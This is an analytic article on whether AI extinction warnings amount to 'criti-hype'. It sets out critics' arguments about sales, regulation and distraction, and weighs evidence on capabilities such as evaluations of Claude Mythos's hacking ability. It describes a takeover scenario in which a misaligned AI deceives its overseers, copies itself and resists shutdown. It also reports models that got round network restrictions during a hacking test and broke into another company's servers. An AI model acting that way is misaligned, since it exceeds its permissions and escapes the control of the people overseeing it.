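# Do AI extinction warnings hype the technology? The "criti-hype" charge, the replies and the evidence

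## What does "criti-hype" mean, and which warnings is it aimed at?

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts its promoters' exaggerated claims and so helps to spread them. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a February 2021 essay. Since 2023, other critics have applied it to public warnings that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. Some of the people who issue these warnings run or work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Critics say the warnings overstate what AI can do, serve those companies' interests and draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and job loss. The people issuing the warnings reply that they are sincere and that the danger is real.

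### Vinsel's essay

Vinsel defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", and conceded that the word was absurd and rather ugly. In the passages that Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel objects to critics who accept an entrepreneur's claim that a product will transform society, but say the change will be for the worse. "It's as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes", he wrote. These critics don't ask whether the product does what its seller says it does.

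He criticized academics as much as journalists. He argued that since at least the 1990s, university researchers had won grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging" technology after another, and that many of them, though not all, had repeated or exaggerated the industry's boldest forecasts. In 2024, according to the summary in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he also objected that scholars who deplore the harm technology does choose to study inventions that hardly anyone uses yet, which therefore cannot be causing that harm.

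Vinsel's first targets included Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020). Both had a large audience; Törnberg (2025) notes that the book became an international best-seller and appeared on Barack Obama's annual reading list. Törnberg places them in a wider literature claiming that masses of personal data give the platforms unprecedented power to modify and control behaviour. Vinsel objected that this idea came from the platforms themselves, which tell advertisers much the same thing.

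The writer Cory Doctorow explained how such criticism might help a company. In an April 2022 post on his blog Pluralistic, he argued that Google and Facebook can charge advertisers a premium because they claim that machine learning lets their advertisements steer people directly. He thought the evidence for this was thin. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. In an experiment on 61 million users, Facebook tried to raise turnout in a US election and gained about 280,000 voters, less than half of one per cent of those users. Obama nevertheless blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people in a speech at Stanford that week, and Doctorow argued that a Google salesman could now quote him to support the company's claims.

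In the Pluralistic post (2021) where he took up Vinsel's term, Doctorow also described a second figure, the technologist who confesses to being an evil genius and wants people to hear the "genius" part. One of his examples was the AI scientist who announces that his work will soon throw masses of people out of their jobs, which sounds like a confession but also implies that the technology will sell well. Unlike Vinsel's critic, who is outside the industry and has been taken in by it, this technologist works inside it and has something to sell. An extinction warning from the head of an AI company looks more like Doctorow's example, although the term "criti-hype" comes from Vinsel's.

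Critics often pair Vinsel's term with an older phrase from the technology historian David C. Brock, who in 2019 contrasted "wishful worries" with the "actual agonies" of the present. A wishful worry is a problem that would be nice to have, because it would mean the technology had worked. The online course provider SuperHi cites two of Brock's examples, which are how people will fight boredom once biotechnology has greatly lengthened their lives, and what ethical dilemmas will arise when brain implants have made some of us into superheroes. Writing on Schneier on Security in 2023, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders applied the phrase to fears of AI catastrophe, but added that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand. The phrase fits these fears less well than Brock's own examples, because many people would gladly put up with boredom to live to 150, but nobody would accept extinction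 for the sake of a technology that worked. Like Brock's examples, though, the fears assume that the technology will turn out to be astonishingly capable.

### Emotion recognition, a case without extinction

The mechanism is easiest to see where the stakes are lower and the science is further along. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) studied the regulation of what he calls impossible AI, meaning systems sold for a task that no system could perform. One of his examples is software marketed as able to read emotions from a person's face. Amazon and Microsoft have offered such software, and Sharma cites a forecast that the world market will pass $70 billion by 2030. These products depend on the theory that each emotion has a uniform outward expression, but research has repeatedly failed to support it, both within and across cultures.

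In 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. A legislature that shared his concern would naturally forbid the police to use it at protests. Sharma finds two faults with such a ban. It would not stop an employer from rejecting an applicant because the software read her face as untrustworthy, or a detective from relying on it in an interview room, although the people they judge are harmed precisely because the software does not work. Worse, the argument for the ban accepts the manufacturer's main claim, that the software reads minds accurately, and the manufacturer could quote the senator to every customer the ban does not cover.

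Sharma prefers the approach that civil-society groups took to the European Union's AI Act. Early debate over the Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, a wishful worry in Brock's sense. The groups argued instead that emotion recognition was pseudoscience and that light restrictions would make it seem legitimate. The final Act prohibits emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools but exempts their use in criminal investigations.

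The argument has two limits. Sharma admits that hyped criticism may well move the public and perhaps the government, so he objects to the laws it produces and the belief it reinforces. The argument also requires the critic to show separately that the vendor's claim is false. Even for emotion recognition, many people in research and industry dispute that such claims are false and expect to overcome the difficulty. Showing that extinction warnings are false is harder still, since most of them concern systems that do not exist yet and that nobody can test.

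### The warnings

The first warning to be widely accused of criti-hype was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on catastrophic risks. Its signatories, more than 1,000 within days, asked for a six-month pause in training some language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The pause would apply to models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released that month. The letter was only partly about extinction. Of its four questions, one was about propaganda and another about automating jobs. The other two were whether to develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation.

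In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called part of the letter criti-hype. The letter had cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 to support the statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". GPT-4 had been released with much publicity about its performance on professional exams such as the bar, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful a language model is in practice. The letter did almost exactly what Vinsel described, taking a capability claim from the vendor and attaching a danger to it.

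The second warning came on 30 May 2023 in a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, wrote and circulated. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included executives at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who founded modern machine learning, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. They head three frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

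The sentence leaves out nearly everything a reader would want in order to judge it: how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, when it might happen, what policy should follow, and what harm AI already does. Some of these omissions must have been needed to get agreement, because people who agree on little else can sign a sentence so short. In PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that many people expressed such concerns in private, while Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

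Unlike the pause letter, the statement includes no claim about what any existing product can do. Critics who call the statement hype therefore have to argue from what it implies about future systems or from who signed it, whereas with the letter they can point to a specific line and the company paper behind it.

The third wave began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that his post had drawn more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger then backed him publicly. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of human extinction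 within the next decade at over 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task, under human control.

Hubinger gave a probability and a time frame, both of which the 2023 statement lacks. Researchers use "p(doom)" to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios listed Hubinger's alongside those of Hinton (10 to 20 per cent), Elon Musk (as much as 20 per cent) and Amodei (25 per cent). These figures do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, whereas Amodei's is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include outcomes well short of extinction. People inside the companies can also use 10 per cent as shorthand for deep uncertainty about something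 unprecedented, while the public may hear it as a measured failure rate, like that of an aircraft.

### How extinction is supposed to happen

People who warn of extinction describe more than one way it could happen. In the simplest, AI lowers the skill needed to design a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure, and someone uses it to kill people. In the other, a developer uses AI systems to build better ones, and the cycle speeds up until humans can neither follow nor contain it, ending in superintelligence. If training has left that system with aims its developers did not intend, it will be more likely to achieve them if it deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. Humans may then die because they are in its way or because it uses the resources they need to live for something else. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's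 board in the same month as these exchanges, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, and that most people could then die.

Both routes require AI to become far more powerful than it was when the first of these warnings appeared. An extinction warning shares that premise with a company's pitch to investors, and to that extent it does resemble Vinsel's inverted press release. The resemblance is unavoidable, because nobody can coherently warn of extinction from a technology they think is weak. A physicist who warned of atomic bombs in 1939 likewise assumed that the bombs would work, and was right. The resemblance alone therefore does not show that a warning is hype. That depends on whether the premise is exaggerated, and Doctorow likewise urged critics to find out what a technology can and cannot do.

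### Truth, sincerity and effect

According to Axios, people widely read Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a nightmarish public relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing". The two readings differ on why he wrote it and whether it would help or hurt the company, but neither has any bearing on whether AI will kill anyone.

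Arguments about criti-hype often confuse whether a warning is true, whether it is sincere and what effects it has. These questions need separate answers. Whether the warning is true depends on what AI systems can do now, what they will be able to do, and whether people will be able to control them. A person might accept every forecast of capability and still expect control to succeed. Whether the warning is sincere depends on the particular people giving it, and the evidence is what they said before they had anything to gain and what they have given up since. Evidence of the warning's effects would come from experiments on readers, investment and lobbying records, and legislation, and a researcher can collect it without knowing whether the speaker was honest.

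Vinsel's definition involves the first question, since hype implies exaggeration, and the third, since criti-hype feeds hype. The definition does not require anyone to be lying. Doctorow thought it entirely possible that the technology companies believed they had a mind-control ray, and on his account their critics helped them whether or not they believed it.

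## What exactly do the critics claim, and where do they differ?

Critics who call extinction warnings hype include linguists, law professors, newspaper columnists, AI entrepreneurs and members of the Trump administration. They want different things from AI policy, and they disagree about whether the people giving the warnings believe them.

### The harm already done

Many of these critics work in AI ethics, the study of how automated systems affect people. Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the charge in Scientific American in August 2023. beSpacific's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* reproduces their opening, where they list wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, criminal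 justice and health care. They contrast research on these harms with "glorified press releases about existential risk". In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the subject of KPFA's *Hyping AI*, they treat predictions of a productivity boom and of a robot apocalypse as two versions of the same hype.

Part of their objection is that extinction warnings make AI companies look less responsible for harm. In a statement quoted by PopSci, DAIR said that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A man arrested because face-recognition software misidentified him can sue the police force that used it, and perhaps the company that sold it. If the danger is a future machine with aims of its own, there is nobody to sue yet.

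Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, went further, saying in a remark quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that the claim of "human-competitive intelligence" causes one of the biggest harms of language models. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) explains how that might happen: overstatement encourages armies and hospitals to use systems that aren't ready, and makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. This harm comes from overestimating AI, so it would exist even if nobody were distracted from other issues.

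Other critics worry mainly that the warnings distract attention. In May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton began speaking publicly about AI's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained of "sci-fi" presented as science and pointed out that experts had been warning about present risks for years. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said in an interview excerpted on fromjason.xyz that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve.

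Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, explained in Undark in 2023 why a company might welcome that. He knew many signatories of the extinction statement, counted some as mentors, and thought most of them were genuinely concerned. But fixing biased or intrusive products takes staff and money, whereas he expected action on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. He anticipated the reply that society can worry about both, and answered that money and attention are finite and that the signatories themselves had asked for extinction risk to be a "priority".

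Calo's forecast of such modest demands now looks less reliable. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. If the government acted on the request, it would burden their employers much more than a workshop would.

### Fear as a sales method

The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant made the commercial argument in the week of the pause letter. He argued that an executive would keep telling the public he was worried about the product he was selling because doomsaying suited OpenAI's marketing. It made people curious enough to try ChatGPT and, more importantly, could frighten large companies into buying. Merchant doubted that individual subscriptions would ever bring in most of OpenAI's income, so he thought the company needed corporate managers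 to believe they couldn't survive the coming upheaval without its tools. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared competitors would do it first, whether or not the machines turned out to be useful.

Noble's managers, though, feared their competitors, not the machines. His history best supports Merchant when the warning is about jobs, because predicting that AI will replace office workers implies that it can do office work. An extinction warning is about a system that nobody can buy yet. It helps sales only if customers treat it as a sign of what current products can do, and Merchant gives no evidence that they do.

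Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a narrower accusation about system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved, and public figures then retold the story. Readers can verify the omission. The article also suggests that companies volunteer such material "perhaps" because it is the best advertising money can't buy, which is a guess about their motive.

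Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the press, distinguished two ways of profiting from AI panic in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. She argued that Sam Altman practises panic marketing because he has products to sell. She thought worse of people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, because "AI panic is their product". Even if such people profit from fear, they don't necessarily help the AI companies. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the companies' work, by airstrikes on data centres if necessary.

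### Rivals and regulators

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control it. According to the editorial, this competition helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The editors also complained that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) counted the editors among critics who want to push the question of existential risk aside.

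Critics inside the industry make the opposite complaint about regulation, that the warnings help bring it about. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He listed other rewards for doomsaying: investors' interest, cheap publicity, the chance to pose as the safe alternative, and business for anyone who sells help with complying with new laws. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on X in October 2023 of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Ng and LeCun had interests of their own. Ng says he is strongly in favour of open source, and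 Meta was then releasing its models' parameters.

Politicians on the American right took up this version. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom the regulation would benefit. That October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture regulators. The commentary became more personal after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* portrays him as a junior employee who joined Anthropic already planning to quit. His rank and short tenure are fair reasons not to treat him as an authority, but they are little evidence about the company's marketing. They also don't apply to Evan Hubinger, who still works there.

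### The arguments of 2026

The writer Richard Seymour makes the most developed recent version of the charge in *The extinction pitch* (2026), an essay first published in Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He begins by arguing that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, because it is a fixed function that runs each time somebody uses it. Researchers may speak of its goals as a convenient way to predict its output, but those goals describe what the model does and don't cause it. The extinction story treats them as causes that can produce further goals, and Seymour says that criti-hype exploits this slip.

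He applies the argument to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety refusals and connected them to software built for such attacks, so in Seymour's view they did what their makers had equipped them to do and "nothing went rogue". But he also says the models inferred where the solutions to their tasks were stored and worked out how to get round restrictions on their network access. People can fear losing control of AI without believing that it wants anything, because a system could still complete its task by means its developers tried to block. A philosophical account of goals can't establish how often that will happen or how far it could go.

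In a second, independent argument, Seymour says he has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and asks why people who think their work has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity carry on with it. His answer is "The risk is the justification." They reason that if conscientious people don't build the technology with proper constraints, others will build it without constraints. On this reasoning, a greater danger makes it more urgent for the careful company to stay in front, and Seymour notes that such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. He adds that the claims have not hurt valuations, citing internal reports that put Anthropic's at $965 billion. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the essay, reports his conclusion that unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation, and obscure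 problems such as employers using the prospect of automation to hold down wages and data centres consuming huge amounts of water and energy.

The computer scientist Cal Newport considers the same puzzle and is much less forgiving. In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, he coined "doom trolling" for reports like one that Anthropic had just published about AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. He imagined Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing while less cautious manufacturers existed. Newport argued that if the companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, he wrote, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

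Newport attributes to Ford the same reasoning that Seymour describes, and rejects it as an excuse. But rejecting it morally doesn't show that nobody believes it. A person may sincerely think that a dangerous race will go ahead anyway and that it is better to be in it, even if that belief is wrong or self-serving. One reader of Newport's post compared the AI companies with the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their product was dangerous and hid it. Another replied that both strategies could help the share price.

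After Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks supported Coxon in September, Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* took the staff at their word and condemned them for building what they regarded as a weapon of mass destruction. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Nathan J. Robinson's magazine Current Affairs, reached a similar position. This criticism uses the warning as evidence against the company rather than calling it hype, and someone who thought the warning perfectly accurate could make the same criticism.

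In October the communication scholar Michael Serazio responded to Coxon's insistence that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that it helps to sell AI "intentional or not". He says companies seeking trillion-dollar share sales need investors to believe that they own the most powerful technology in history. He also supplies the step missing from Merchant's argument by explaining why the warning would appeal to customers: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

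It is a good joke, but Serazio's own evidence from advertising doesn't fit it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Other commercials he mentions show AI organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter. His explanation is that companies must make an unpopular, artificial technology feel authentic. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to ordinary customers. Fear might still work on investors and governments, who have different reasons to care about the technology's power.

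### Bad faith or effects

The critics make two charges that need different evidence. The bad-faith charge is that people who issue the warning don't believe it and do so for gain. The effects charge is that the warning makes the technology seem more powerful than it is and helps the companies, whatever the speaker believes.

Merchant comes close to the bad-faith version. He speaks of Altman's "conflicted genius schtick" and argues that nobody who was truly worried would have attached the technology to a search engine. Sacks's accusation is also of this kind, as is Bode's in *Selling You The End Of The World*, which says that doomsday scenarios exist to misrepresent software and to spook lawmakers. Calo, Seymour and Serazio hold the effects version. The Nature editorial's passage on investment and regulation also requires only the effects version, since even an entirely honest warning could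 lead nations to race to build AI.

Several critics do not fit neatly into either group. Newport considers both possibilities and condemns the companies in either case. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the 2023 statement "a form of bluffing", then told PopSci of its signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." Bender's remarks to the BBC in 2026, repeated in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), make the distraction sound deliberate, but her case about present harms would stand even if it were not. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball suggests that the industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it.

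In his letter in The Batch, Ng says he has seen people make mild statements about danger, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks a wish to stay consistent then keeps them going, though he declines to guess any particular person's motives. If he is right, people can sincerely hold a belief that comes more from attention and praise than from evidence. It would then be wrong to accuse them of bad faith, but their sincerity would be a poor reason to trust them.

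Merchant's inference from benefit to motive is weak by itself, because people can also benefit from saying things that are true. It also barely applies to signatories with no AI products to sell. The version of the charge that concerns the warnings' effects avoids both problems, but it needs evidence that those effects occur.

### Claims that evidence could settle

Without the motives, the charge comes down to five factual claims.

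| Claim | What the critic asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | AI cannot do what the warning assumes, and is not on course to do it | Measured capabilities that keep up with the forecasts |
| Inflated belief | People who read warnings come to think AI more capable than it is | Experiments in which readers' estimates of its abilities do not rise |
| Money | Warnings bring companies investment or customers they would otherwise lack | Investors and buyers who ignore the warnings or take fright |
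| Favourable rules | Warnings lead to laws that spare large developers or burden their rivals | Laws that mainly burden the large developers, over their opposition |
| Distraction | Warnings reduce the attention, money or law devoted to present harms | Present harms receiving as much as they would have without the warnings |

A critic can be wrong that the warnings exaggerate and still be right about money, rules and distraction. Serazio allows for this by saying that the risks can be real. By Vinsel's definition, however, a warning that doesn't exaggerate isn't criti-hype, even if it sells shares. A seismologist who correctly predicts an earthquake may gain clients for her consultancy, but that is no reason for her to keep quiet. The effects of a warning are therefore an objection to giving it at all only if it also exaggerates. If it doesn't, the critic can still object to how people warn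 or to what companies do with the attention.

Critics who make claims about regulation also need to specify which rules they mean. The editors of Nature thought doomsday talk weakens arguments for regulating the industry, while Ng, LeCun and Sacks thought it brings too much regulation. If both sides mean regulation in general, they can't both be right, and a critic who makes both arguments could cite any law, or the absence of one, as proof.

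The two complaints are compatible if they refer to different laws. Some rules, such as licences or compulsory safety tests, apply to the development of powerful models. A large company can hire people to deal with these more easily than a university group that gives its model away. Other rules, on discrimination, surveillance, copyright or working conditions, apply to how companies make and use AI now. Warnings could bring more rules on development and fewer on present uses. That would fit Whittaker's complaint about the problem regulation needs to solve, and Calo's remark that the extinction threat suggests "easier rules" the industry would love. The critics would still have different aims, since Ng objects to the burdens on open models, while Hanna and Bender want protection from the harms that AI already causes.

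Calo noted that Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if its regulations became too burdensome. A company might do both because it wants rules for future dangers but not for its current products, or because it dislikes being regulated at all. Distinguishing these motives requires looking at which bills the companies supported and which they tried to weaken.

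## Do the warnings exaggerate what AI can do?

By Vinsel's definition, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates. An extinction warning might overstate what present systems do, what later systems will do, or how likely extinction is, and it can be wrong about just one of these. For example, a company might describe its newest model accurately but wrongly expect superintelligence to follow, or superintelligence might arrive and not kill anyone.

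Some critics see little need to check the warnings about AI, because so many earlier predictions of doom have failed. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, recalls the panics over overpopulation, the millennium bug and the black holes some people feared the Large Hadron Collider would create. Writing for the same left-wing magazine as Seymour, he uses "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" to argue that past false alarms don't show that there is no danger now.

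### Models held back as dangerous

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. The company explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. The staged release caused some argument at the time, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). One reason OpenAI gave for publishing the two largest versions was that it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

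OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, and it may have been one. But would-be propagandists could not get the best version for most of those nine months, so the lack of misuse is partly what we would expect if the precaution had worked. Because none of OpenAI's stated reasons concerned extinction, GPT-2 is a poor precedent for the complaint that developers make up extinction risks, though it is a fair one for the complaint that they overrate their new models.

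In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model on similar grounds, and this time outsiders tested it. The company presented Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public because of its hacking skill, and gave it only to participants in Project Glasswing. The next day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made the model's job easier by testing it without sandboxing, a protection that limits what a compromised program can reach. He added that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played", he wrote, although he also took the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defences needed attention.

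Other sceptics looked at Anthropic's own figures. The company reported that Claude Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6 per cent for its earlier model Opus 4.6. Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that this looked like solid incremental progress, not a nightmarish leap. The improvement seems more dramatic if one counts failures, which fell by about half. *Against credulous AI hype* recommends treating everything a company publishes about a new model as advertising, which may be true but needs checking. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about extinction gather.

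The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, tested Mythos on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network before reaching the industrial part.

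AISI described the limits of its test as plainly as the results. Its networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* presents that uncertainty as the main finding.

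Some of the disagreement arose because people tested different models under the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some benchmark results came from an early internal version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Glasswing participants received a much stronger one. People who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 may therefore have been right about the early version. In May AISI reported results for a newer version than the one it had first tested, which Epoch AI says was the stronger model given to Glasswing participants. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

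Marcus was right to doubt a newspaper columnist's worry that children could accidentally take down the power grid, because nothing AISI measured supports it. He was probably wrong to treat the restriction as just a publicity stunt, because AISI, a public body with nothing to sell, found a capability that no previous model had shown. The advance was incremental if one counts steps, with six more completed out of 32, but not if one counts whether the model can finish, which is what matters to an attacker who wants the whole network.

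AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend. AISI calls its set of tasks narrow, so the estimate may not hold outside hacking.

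### The record of the sceptics

In 2023 many experts played down what language models could do. While Google's Bard was still new, UnHerd quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks telling everyone to "calm down already" and Yann LeCun saying that such systems came nowhere near human intelligence. In June, Marcus told AFP that existential threats might currently be "overblown" (*Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023). Later progress does not refute these claims, because all three were talking about the systems of the day.

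Some critics make a stronger dismissal, based on how the models work. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, Marcus called them "autocomplete on steroids". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects more examples from left-wing writers, including Doctorow's remark that AI is "just a word guessing program". Such remarks were still common in September 2026, when Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* said that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". An article in TechCentral.ie argued that language models cannot reason and have no memory or mental model of the world.

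"Word guessing" is a roughly accurate description of how a language model produces text, but it fails as an argument about the model's limits. AISI notes that two years before it tested Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks. Mythos passed most of the hard ones. Both Mythos and the earlier models guess words, so the label can't explain why the earlier ones failed or help predict what the next model will do. A model must also have learned something about which attacks succeed in order to guess the next command in a successful one.

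The psychologist Steven Pinker made a better argument in an open letter, where he objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and that the trend will eventually pass human intelligence. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress at each new version since GPT-2 in 2019.

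According to Alexander, Pinker's doubts about AI have a bad record. That is a reason to discount Pinker's next doubt, but it doesn't show that the trend will continue. Marcus calls the opposite mistake, assuming that a trend will continue, the trillion-pound baby fallacy. A baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it at that rate until it leaves for college. Marcus says several things could slow AI down, such as shortages of energy and chips, or problems that current methods can't handle.

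Experts who make numerical forecasts have also tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts and proven forecasters to predict how well models will perform. It concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. If the field usually exaggerated, we would expect its forecasts to be too high, not too low.

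### Where the models fell short

Benchmarks are only part of the evidence, though, and several results support the critics. The best-known graph in the debate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It shows the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR added Mythos in May 2026, the figure reached about sixteen hours, and alarm spread online. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that half is a low bar and that METR's version of the graph for 80 per cent success shows much shorter tasks. The graph covers only software, and some of the recent gains probably come from tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and check code. On a broader index of abilities, Mythos was close to the existing trend. Marcus guessed that it would manage less than 20 per cent of the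 jobs on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid online work a system can do.

How much reliability matters depends on the use. A hospital can't use a system that is right half the time, but a criminal might, because he often loses little when an attempt fails. If each attempt to break into a network has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, someone who tries ten times has a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once. A machine trying to take control from humans would be closer to the hospital's position, because most of the many steps in its plan would have to work and one visible failure could lead people to shut it down.

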